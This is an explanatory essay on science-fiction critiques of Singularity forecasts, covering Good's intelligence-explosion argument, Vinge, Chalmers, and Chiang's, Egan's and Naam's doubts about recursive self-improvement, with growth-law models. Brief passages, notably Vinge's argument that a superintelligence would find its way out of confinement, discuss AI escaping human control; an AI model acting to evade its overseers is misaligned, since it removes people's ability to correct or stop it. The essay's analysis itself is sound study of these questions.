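# Science-fiction critiques of the Singularity and of transhumanist forecasts

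## What the Singularity and transhumanist forecasts claim

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and after which nobody can foresee what happens. People who predict one usually expect a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Many expect it to arise through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one, and so on. They call the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff, which is "hard" if it takes hours to months and "soft" if it takes years.

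Transhumanism is the wider view that people can and should use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human minds. Its boldest proposal is uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer by scanning and simulating the brain. A transhumanist may want only a longer, healthier life and have no opinion on the Singularity, whereas a Singularitarian expects it and thinks that people should prepare for it or bring it about safely.

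Science-fiction writers did much to spread these ideas, and several have since attacked them as forecasts. Vernor Vinge, a novelist who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, gave the Singularity its name. Ted Chiang, Greg Egan, Charles Stross, Bruce Sterling, Kim Stanley Robinson and Ramez Naam each dispute some part of the case for these forecasts. The core of that case comes from a statistician and predates all of their books.

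### Good's argument

I. J. Good broke German codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park and later worked on early computers. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the hard part of artificial intelligence was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would probably cost many times as much, but one with that of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how its own parts fit together and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good expected science to advance faster after that than it ever had, and he guessed that this would happen in 1978.

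The version that people still quote is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

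The definition is uncontroversial, and few people would deny that designing machines takes intellect. The argument depends on whether anyone can build such a machine, and on whether each machine's designs would keep improving on the last by a worthwhile amount.

Good defended the starting point with an economic argument, which the documentary maker James Barrat quotes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since there is an easier and well-known way to make human brains. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would not pay, but replied that engineers who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. His whole argument depends on this guess about how intelligence scales with spending. He allowed in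 1962 that a brain above a certain size might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as firms and countries do, and that machines might never rise above useful, uninspired work. He still thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling on improvement.

Good opened the 1965 paper by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He added that the machine would be the last invention people need make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later writers often omit. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

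### Vinge's essay

Good's explosion starts with a machine, but *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, describes four possible beginnings. Computers might "wake up" with superhuman intelligence, or large networks might do so together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Vinge suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building a mind from scratch, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems. In a later interview with Richard Marshall, he added a fifth path, in which the tiny processors embedded in everyday objects together become a superhuman being.

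Vinge expected very fast change afterwards, by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can work, because every variation has to be tried out in the world. Humans can run the trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds that ran such trials at far higher speeds would leave the human past as far behind as humans have left the lower animals. Vinge told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that he first used the word "singularity" for this in 1982, on a panel at an AI conference. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained why he chose the word. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, though nothing there has to become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know.

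Vinge also predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, based on decades of steady improvement in computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge was more specific and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

An estimate of this kind depends on how much computing a brain does, and experts disagreed about that. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, a minority thought the largest computers then were within three orders of magnitude of a brain. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away. A few thought single neurons might compute so much that machines were ten orders of magnitude short. If hardware doubles in power every two years, a gap of three orders closes in 20 years and a gap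 of ten orders in 66, so the disagreement could move the estimated date by almost half a century.

Vinge did not believe that governments could prevent the Singularity, even if all of them feared it, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or artistic advantage that somebody will take. He also doubted that people could confine a superintelligence. He argued that if your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you, you would find a way out over some years of your own time. Rules strict enough to restrain the machine's mind, he argued, would also make it less able than unrestricted rivals, which competition would favour. He counted human extinction among the possible results.

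In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on the concept, and thirteen did. In a reply that Hanson (1998) passed on in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge reduced his view to two claims: superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues, and the progress that follows would be qualitatively harder to understand than any in the past. Neither claim mentions a runaway. *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, another message in the debate, says most thoughtful people would grant that superhuman AI may well appear if our descendants go on improving their technology for a billion years. The radical claim, which remains open to argument, is that it will appear within decades and then transform itself within a few years.

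### The speed explosion

A neat argument for "a few years" considers only speed. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and quotes a version published in 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a well-known writer on the dangers of AI. If computer designers take two years to double the speed of computers, and AIs as able as those designers take over the job, then after two years the AIs run twice as fast. Their next two years of work therefore take one calendar year, the two years after that take six months, and so on.

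| Doubling | Time it takes | Time since the start | Speed, against a human designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3 years 6 months | 8 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 3 years 9 months | 16 times |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 4 years less 1.4 days | 1,024 times |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 4 years less 2 minutes | about 1 million times |

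The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never passes 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

The four-year limit depends on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. If each doubling took one and a half times as much thinking as the last, the limit would be eight years. If each took twice as much, the extra work would exactly cancel the extra speed. Every doubling would then take two calendar years, which is the same steady exponential growth the computer industry already had.

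A second assumption is that only the designers' thinking takes time. If each generation also needed a fixed three months in a chip factory, twenty doublings would take about nine years. That is still very fast, but the curve would no longer reach infinity by a particular date. Hanson raised a related doubt in the 1998 debate. He read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up with the processors involved, and saw immediate problems with that claim if one measures progress as economists do, by the growth of world product.

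Chalmers grants that physics forbids the infinite version, but he argues that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so a process that stopped at those limits would still far surpass human intelligence. In a 1996 article, Yudkowsky expected a Singularity by 2021. He later marked the article obsolete and gave up both the date and the argument from hardware trends.

### The intelligence explosion

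Vinge and Chalmers both distinguish faster thinking from better thinking. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after living the equivalent of a thousand years. He called faster thinking alone "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for minds that differ from ours in quality. Chalmers argues more generally that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent, though they reinforce each other. If each machine took two years of its own working time to produce a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and this continued without end, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within four calendar years.

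To examine the intelligence explosion by itself, Chalmers defines three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, a far more cautious forecast than Vinge's. Each step is conditional on there being no "defeaters", such as disasters, a lack of desire to go on, or active prevention.

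He offers two arguments that AI will arrive. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too. He leaves out consciousness by measuring intelligence only by behaviour.

Getting from human-level AI to AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than any human, depends on how the human-level AI was made. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds, but nobody knows how to improve it to make more intelligent ones. Brain simulation has the same limitation, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers expects that a learning program or artificial evolution could be improved to produce greater intelligence.

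The last move, from AI+ to AI++, depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This assumption plays the same role as the constant two years in the speed explosion. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, and intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument itself, though he finds the proportionality thesis plausible. He suggests that the fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed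 nothing important.

Percentages like these make sense only if intelligence can be measured on a single scale, and many people doubt that it can. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't need such a scale. It needs some ability that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, and a link between that ability and the others that people care about. Without that link, there could be an explosion in programming but none in science or statecraft. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He thought that if anything prevented an explosion, it would most likely be a decision by people or machines not to have one.

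### Forecasters and novelists

The best-known forecaster after Vinge is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He bases his dates on a "law of accelerating returns", the idea that technologies improve exponentially and that when one nears its limits, another takes over. Chalmers, crediting Yudkowsky, notes that Kurzweil's case for acceleration, Vinge's horizon beyond which prediction fails and Good's explosion are separate ideas. An objection to one may not affect the others. For example, a levelling-off in computer hardware would undermine Kurzweil's dates without refuting Good.

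Many of these people met on the mailing list of the extropians, an optimistic, largely libertarian transhumanist group of the late 1980s and 1990s. Two graduate students with no money started the group's Extropy Institute, as one of them recalls in the Roots of Progress newsletter. The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species* describes discussions on the list ranging from nanotechnology, digital cash and uploading to science fiction. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* includes Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the list's members. Hanson's 1998 invitations included the novelists Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick as well as Good, Moravec and Minsky, and he held the open discussion on the extropians' list.

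In February 2001 Charles Stross, another member, set out the Singularity argument as a chain of conditions in *Re: The non-existence of posthumans* (Stross, 2001) and asked the others to find fault with it. If intelligence is a computational process, then a machine of human ability, once built, can build another, and more processors will make it think faster. He wrote that this much gives only very rapid improvement in familiar things, such as a cheap fusion reactor if there is an easy way to make one. A real Singularity requires higher orders of intelligence than ours. He had no evidence for those, and he called that step "the big leap of faith". In the same exchange Max More, a leading extropian, described himself as something of a Singularity sceptic who expected a powerful swell of change rather than a sudden spike.

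Stross also told the list about an experiment in which researchers had coupled simulated neurons to living ones from a spiny lobster, and called it the first real case of uploading. His 2005 novel *Accelerando* opens with a chapter titled "Lobsters" and has uploaded lobsters among its characters. The book's three parts are "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity". In an interview from around the time of publication, quoted in HiLobrow's *HADRON AGE SF (42)*, he took it as given that mature nanotechnology would exist by the late 21st century. Twenty years later he told AFP that the extropians' list was one of his inspirations and that he believed Kurzweil had "strip-mined" it for his own books.

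Greg Egan's novels, in turn, found readers among the forecasters. *Permutation City* (1994) is about people who run as software, and *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000) opens with a question from the novel about when changing oneself amounts to dying. In *Diaspora* (1997), according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Egan, Greg*, a cosmic disaster kills the minority who have kept their bodies on Earth, and the uploaded survivors scatter through the universe. The novelist Calum Chace told Five Books that Egan is well known among people who think about the future of AI and almost unknown outside those circles. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, chose *Diaspora* for Shepherd as his favourite Egan book and recommended Egan above other writers for a sense of how weird the future could be.

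Vinge drew on both fiction and forecasts. In his 2005 talk he cited *Accelerando* alongside Kurzweil and Moravec as accounts of a soft takeoff, and Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" as an account of a hard one. He thought a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and found it very hard to be optimistic about one. He told Marshall that science fiction had been a conversation across the decades, with stories as the sentences. Stross and Egan therefore know the forecasts as participants in that conversation. For the same reason, a novel and a forecast that agree may share a source, in which case their agreement adds nothing to the evidence for either.

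### Vinge's doubts and the critics' arguments

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk given in San Francisco in February 2007, Vinge (2007) considered the possibility that he was wrong. He still called the Singularity the most likely outcome for the near future, barring catastrophes. But he thought forecasters should work through the alternatives, and he described what it would look like if the Singularity didn't happen.

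One plausible reason the Singularity might never happen, in Vinge's view, is that nobody works out how to write the software. Large projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware then fail more and more spectacularly, some so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop asking for better chips because they cannot use them, manufacturers slow down, and computing power stops growing even though no physical limit is near. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 asking where the Singularity had gone. In his 2005 talk he had suggested that perhaps the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If so, a millionfold gain in hardware adds only twice as much effectiveness as a thousandfold gain.

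Vinge described three long-term futures in which the Singularity does not happen. In "A Return to MADness", nations return to nuclear confrontation and eventually use their weapons. In "The Golden Age", population falls gently and people live long and well. In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. Vinge thought this last future the most probable, according to the Long Now Foundation, which hosted the talk, and he urged cheap access to space so that humanity would not depend on a single planet. The talk also gave his forecast a list of signs that it was failing, which Good's forecast had lacked. He told Marshall that another sign would be a growing number of claims about an "invisible" Singularity, which would probably be a defence by enthusiasts after no visible one had occurred.

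Science-fiction critics raise several objections to these forecasts, most of which do not concern bad software or nuclear war. Ted Chiang and Ramez Naam dispute recursive self-improvement, arguing that intelligence does not give a mind the means to build a more intelligent one, or that each improvement is harder than the last. Charles Stross argues that nobody has a good reason to build a humanlike machine with a will of its own, even if engineers could. Kim Stanley Robinson and others object to uploading and to emigration into space because human minds depend on bodies and human bodies depend on the Earth. The novelist Steve Stirling described the Singularity as the Christian Rapture with technical trimmings, in the exchange that Stross was answering in 2001. Chiang also argues that people who fear a runaway superintelligence are describing the corporations around them. Some critics complain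 that forecasters treat stories as observations, which is also a concern with the critics' own arguments because they write stories for a living.

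## The argument that machines cannot keep making themselves smarter

Good's argument requires each machine to design a better one. Ted Chiang and Ramez Naam doubt that this would keep working, and Greg Egan doubts that there is any higher kind of understanding to reach. Egan and Naam believe that people can build conscious software, so they disagree with the forecasters mainly about what would happen next.

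### Definitions, IQ scores and a roundworm

In March 2021 *The New Yorker* published *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, an essay by Ted Chiang, who wrote the story behind the film *Arrival*. Its subtitle, reprinted in Locus' *Blinks* (2021), predicts that the singularity "will probably never come". According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, the essay argues against the idea that programs could keep designing better versions of themselves indefinitely.

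Chiang compares Good's argument with a proof of God's existence by Anselm, an eleventh-century theologian. Anselm defined God as the greatest being anyone can conceive. He reasoned that a being that exists is greater than one that people merely imagine, so the greatest conceivable being must exist. The usual objection is that nobody can define a thing into existence. Chiang thinks Good tried something similar when he defined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity and deduced an intelligence explosion from the definition.

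This criticism is only partly fair to Good, who based his claim that the machine would exist on a guess about cost, not on deduction. But he did deduce the intelligence explosion, writing that it would "unquestionably" follow, although his definition of the machine supports at most one round of improvement.

Chiang next considers a person with an IQ of 300, who might find a way to raise other people's IQs, but perhaps only to 200. Everyone else would benefit enormously, but the process would then stop, because nobody with an IQ of 200 could do better than the person with an IQ of 300 had done.

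Improvement can also slow toward a limit, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns. If a mind with an IQ of 300 builds one at 350, which builds one at 375, and the gains keep halving, no mind will pass 400, though each is smarter than its designer. IQ is a poor scale for this, since it ranks people against other people and nobody knows what a score of 300 would mean, but the arithmetic would be the same on a better scale.

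Chiang's case of 300 and 200 fits people better than it fits programs. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that an AI can easily make a copy of itself that is just as intelligent as the original. A program at 300 would therefore never be limited to a successor at 200. Copying would not raise its intelligence above 300, however, so the plateau at 400 remains possible.

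Chiang also doubts that anyone understands minds well enough to improve them. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302, and although biologists have mapped all of them, they still cannot fully explain how the worm behaves.

This would be a strong objection if engineers had to understand a mind before they could improve it. Evolution produced human brains from much smaller ones without understanding them. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this history in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, had written an essay that anticipated several of Chiang's points. Yudkowsky asks why an argument for a ceiling on intelligence would not also have ruled out humans becoming much more capable than chimpanzees. Engineers have also improved neural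 networks for years without fully understanding how a trained network works. They change the design or the training, measure the result and keep what helps. This method suits software better than brains, because an engineer can alter one copy of a program and discard it if it gets worse.

### A fast programmer and a compiler

A machine no cleverer than a person might still be much faster. Chiang imagines a human-level programmer sped up a hundred times, so that it does a century of work in a year. At 1,000 lines of code a day, with no days off, it would write 36.5 million lines in that century of work, fewer than the 45 million reportedly in a single commercial product, Windows XP (2001).

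The example is evidence against the idea that one fast human-level mind would transform the world overnight, but it is a weaker argument against many copies of that mind. Two copies would write 73 million lines in the year. The novelist William Hertling, answering Naam, illustrates the point with chess. Perhaps a few thousand people play extremely well, while millions of computers can run the best chess program because anyone can install it. Gwern adds that producing a world-class human Go player takes millions of children and at least 15 years of training, whereas AlphaZero, which plays at a superhuman level, can be copied to another machine.

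Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider AI systems that match expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's. They estimate that the computers now available to one leading developer could run enough copies to equal at least millions of top researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands.

A million copies would not do a million times the work of one. They would duplicate each other's efforts, wait for each other's results and share the same blind spots. Yudkowsky accepts that speed alone would also bring much less than a proportional gain. He guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but their computers stayed the same, the field might advance only 50 times faster. No measurement supports this guess, but a factor of 50 would compress half a century of work into a year.

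Chiang uses a compiler to illustrate the limits of self-improvement. A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run, and an optimising compiler produces instructions that run faster. Since a compiler is also a program, its programmers can feed it its own code. If an older, cruder compiler produced the first version, the new one will produce a faster version of itself. When the programmers repeat the process with the faster version, they get exactly the same program back, so the compiler can improve itself only once.

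The obvious reply is that the compiler applies a fixed list of techniques, so once it has applied them all to itself, it cannot improve itself further. An AI that did research would look for techniques that were not on the list. Chiang can fairly answer that this only restates the problem, because people supplied the new techniques in every compiler so far. His example shows that a program can be excellent at improving other programs without contributing anything to its own next version.

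*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a test that separates the two cases. A system achieves "recursive gain" when it helps produce a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work, or a larger improvement with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from one system to the next. Chiang's compiler fails at the second step, while an AI that finds a better way to train AIs passes that step but might fail at the next.

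### Civilisations and single minds

Chiang thinks recursive self-improvement does happen, but "at the level of human civilization as a whole". De Vries quotes this in *Until Its Time Comes* and mostly agrees, but objects that there is "more than one way to Rome". *From Grind to Grasp* describes how the process works in civilisations. Writing, printing and digital networks let people keep and build on what others have learned, and more people can then work in parallel. Progress can speed up when these benefits outweigh the growing difficulty of new discoveries.

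Chollet had drawn a stronger conclusion from the same observation. He argued that billions of people, working over thousands of years, will build an AI more intelligent than any one of them, but that this AI will be no more able than a single person to build a more intelligent AI alone.

Yudkowsky answers with the example of Go. People developed Go strategy over a very long period and passed it on through books and teaching. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero taught itself the game from scratch and surpassed all human players in three days. A single system can therefore outdo a civilisation's accumulated work on some problems, and Yudkowsky asks why AI design should be an exception. Part of the answer is that Go has fixed rules and an exact score, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from each. Nobody has an exact score for general intelligence. AlphaGo Zero also did not design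 itself or anything else, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. He cites it as an example of fast gains in ability without self-improving AI.

Yudkowsky's other example is a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. He infers that human brains combine inefficiently because speech connects them slowly, and that a machine could beat a thousand people with less computing power than a thousand brains have. This holds for chess, where a team has to agree on one move at a time, but the match is weaker evidence about work that a team can divide into parts, such as writing Windows XP.

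Another difficulty for Chiang is that if minds improve themselves by pooling what they learn, millions of AI copies that share their results would be well placed to do it. They would be more like a civilisation than like Chiang's lone programmer. His account gives a reason to doubt that one program could improve itself in isolation, but it doesn't explain why the civilisation doing the improving has to consist of people.

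### Egan's notebook

In a 2009 interview with the critic Russell Blackford, Greg Egan argued that people have already crossed the threshold that matters. He compared minds to computers, citing Turing completeness, the principle that a computer able to perform a few basic operations can, with the right program, do any calculation that another computer can. Egan said his 1988 Amiga could do almost anything his 2008 iMac could, if he were patient enough to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that the same is broadly true of minds. Other beings might think faster or know more, but they would use the same basic tools of abstract reasoning. Given enough patience and "a very large notebook", people could understand whatever a billion-year-old alien civilisation had to tell them.

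If Egan is right, Vinge's "strong superhumanity" does not exist, and Chalmers's AI++, the highest of his three grades of machine, would differ from a person only in speed, memory and knowledge. Egan would answer Vinge's example of the speeded-up dog by saying that people, unlike dogs, have mastered abstract reasoning.

Gwern replies that an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks might in some sense come to understand human civilisation, but no such ant will ever exist. Gwern adds that the understanding would be in the notebooks, not in the ant. Egan could reject the comparison, because an ant cannot reason abstractly and so would not know how to use a notebook. The point about where the understanding lies is harder to dismiss, because a person could check every line of a billion-page proof, find no errors, and still not understand why the theorem is true.

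An example from Yudkowsky supports both sides. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of a modern air conditioner could not have known that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. As Egan would expect, a good teacher could have explained this fairly quickly. But nobody in 1517 could have given that explanation, and a rival who knew the physics would have had the advantage until somebody worked it out.

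Egan said that the old Amiga could match the iMac except at responding to outside events in real time. That exception matters because a calculation that takes an hour on one computer takes nearly fourteen months on another that is 10,000 times slower. The slower computer gets the same answer, but too late for anyone who needs it within a year. So even if people could in principle understand everything a faster machine could, the machine would keep its whole practical advantage in science, business or war. Egan's argument counts against the claim that people could never comprehend a superintelligence, but it leaves open how quickly one might arrive.

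Egan gave more of an opinion than an argument about whether machines can keep making themselves smarter. He granted that an AI that rewrites itself to become better at rewriting itself breaks no obvious law of physics or logic, but said that people who think such an AI overwhelmingly likely "are waving their hands at close to the speed of light".

### Naam on rising difficulty

Ramez Naam writes novels about brain implants and uploaded minds, and has taught at Singularity University. He first published his argument on Charles Stross's blog in 2014 and later updated it in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He starts with computational chemistry, which is still hard even though a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing than it did when the field began in the 1950s. Exact calculations become hopeless for systems of more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate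 methods need four times as much computation when the system doubles in size.

Naam calculates that if the work of designing an intelligence grows with the square of the intelligence the designer is aiming for, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could design one only 19% more intelligent than itself, and the series would level off at twice the first AI's intelligence.

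A follow-up post by Naam, which Gwern quotes, gives the assumptions behind these figures. The team has an intelligence of 1, and the work needed to build an AI is the square of the AI's intelligence. The team built an AI of intelligence 2, which took 4 units of work. In the same time, that AI can do twice as much work, or 8 units, which is enough to build an AI of intelligence √8, or about 2.83. That AI can do about 11.3 units and build one of about 3.36. Each percentage gain is about half the previous one, and intelligence never exceeds 4.

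The ceiling depends heavily on the assumed difficulty. The same calculation gives a ceiling of about 2.8 if the work grows with the cube of intelligence, 8 if the exponent is 1.5, and 2,048 if it is 1.1. In the last case, the series passes 1,000 in the 26th generation. Naam concludes that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty is linear or very close to it, and he is right that each of these series levels off. But a machine a thousand times as intelligent as the team that built it would satisfy most people's idea of a superintelligence, and it could escape human control even if its growth later levelled off. As Gwern notes, neither Good nor Vinge required growth without limit.

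Gwern's main objection is that Naam holds resources fixed. Each machine in the series gets the same amount of time on the same hardware and is then replaced by the next. If the AI of intelligence 2 works for twice as long, it can do 16 units of work and build a machine of intelligence 4. That machine needs four periods to build one of intelligence 8. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so progress is slow but has no ceiling. If the number of computers also doubles each time, every doubling takes the same time. In Gwern's view, the limit is therefore how much computing an AI can obtain, and nobody has come near the physical limits of that.

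Gwern also argues from animals that intelligence remains important despite diminishing returns. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a house mouse but is not eleven times as clever, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron presumably added less than the last, yet humans still took over the planet. Naam's chemistry example is also weaker now, because it listed protein folding among the problems that decades of computing had failed to solve. Gwern points to DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which has since learned to predict the shapes of most proteins well without solving the exact equations.

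Naam also cites chip design, a real feedback loop, as evidence. Intel employs tens of thousands of people and a vast number of processors to design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. This has produced Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but the time per doubling has stayed roughly constant. Chan and colleagues accept that chip design is a feedback loop, but they expect AI to do more of the work in AI research than chips do in chip design. A faster chip speeds up an engineer's software but not the engineer's thinking, while an AI that replaces the engineer speeds up both.

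### The growth law

Chiang's plateau and Naam's rising difficulty both concern how the speed of improvement depends on the intelligence already reached. A common way to write this is

dI/dt = k·I^r

where I is intelligence, dI/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r shows how strongly greater intelligence speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, a system twice as intelligent improves twice as fast. If r is 0, it improves no faster than before.

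The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) distinguishes three cases in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. When r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. When r is above 1, the curve in theory reaches infinity at a definite date. The table shows the results if the first doubling of intelligence takes two years.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
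|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes twice as long | 2,046 years |
| 0.5 | takes 1.41 times as long | about 150 years |
| 1 | takes the same time | 20 years |
| 1.5 | takes 0.71 times as long | 6.6 years |
| 2 | takes half as long | just under 4 years |

The bottom row shows the speed explosion that Yudkowsky described in 1996. The row for r = 1 corresponds to Intel's record. The top row corresponds to Naam's assumption about difficulty, if the machines can take as long as they need.

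For people living through the first thousandfold increase, an r just below 1 is fairly similar to an r just above it. That increase takes ten doublings, or about 28 years if r is 0.9 and about 15 years if r is 1.1. Mathematically the two cases are opposites, since one keeps slowing down forever and the other reaches infinity.

No value of r produces the plateau at 400, because growth under this law may become very slow but never stops. A plateau needs an extra term that is negligible at first and eventually cancels the growth, as overcrowding does in an animal population. Ord thinks that some limit of this kind will probably end any real explosion, and that perhaps nobody in the field believes in the infinite version. The dispute is about how far above human ability the limit lies. Chiang's example puts it close to the starting point without giving a reason, and Good's argument gives no reason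 to think it is far away.

The shape of the formula is also an assumption. A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, describes a machine whose rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence, so its progress would be barely faster than linear. Ord studies a rate proportional to I·log(I), where I is intelligence. Growth is then faster than any exponential, but intelligence never becomes infinite in a finite time.

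### Why harder ideas do not settle the matter

Naam's premise, that ideas get harder to find, is compatible with an explosion. Ord shows this with a model that economists use for research. One number, β, measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Another, λ, measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time, and is below 1 if they get in each other's way. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Every gain in the AI's efficiency is then also a gain in the number of researchers, and the exponent comes out as

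r = 1 + λ − β.

If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, ideas get steadily harder to find, but r is still 1.2. With a fixed number of human researchers, the same difficulty would slow progress. To rule out an explosion in this model, a critic has to show that β is larger than λ, not just above zero.

The model measures how efficiently an AI system with human-level ability uses its computers, so the amount of labour grows explosively. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as a lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Chiang and Egan could accept all of this without believing in any higher form of mind.

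Hertling agrees with Naam that a hard takeoff is unlikely, because an AI would need time to test changes to itself. An AI with 1,000 ideas for improving itself might need ten hours to train each version and two more to check that nothing else had got worse. One round of improvement would then take 1.4 years. The first AI might occupy 10,000 computers, so it could not run many tests at once. But if Moore's law continued, the same AI would need 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty. Hertling expects this to lead to a civilisation of fast artificial minds that people could not predict or control, even without an intelligence explosion.

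Ord uses mathematics to reach a similar conclusion about testing. He uses "generation time" to mean the time one trip around the loop takes. If it stays fixed, like the three months in the chip factory, the curve can never become vertical, however large each improvement is. A period of faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when the generation time could shrink no further. Hertling's 1.4 years was an illustration that assumed there were few computers. Chan and colleagues say that training a new model is probably the longest step today. It can take three months or more, though developers can also improve an existing model without starting again.

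### Thorstad's case for the sceptics

*Against the singularity hypothesis*, by David Thorstad, is the fullest philosophical statement of the doubts about growth. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude, which he considers an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence. A famous model from 1960 also projected accelerating growth, fitting the world's population to a curve that reached infinity in 2026, but demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

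Much of Thorstad's evidence concerns research productivity. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields slowed. The semiconductor industry had to increase its research effort eighteenfold to keep Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014. Thorstad argues that the difficulty of making further progress lies in the problems themselves, so artificial researchers would face it too.

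The semiconductor figures can also support the opposite view. Research effort grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in the same 43 years. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of the transistor count. That would have been more than enough for progress to accelerate if better chips had supplied the additional research effort themselves, but a chip with twice as many transistors does not do twice as much research. How much research labour a better AI adds therefore matters as much as how hard new ideas are to find.

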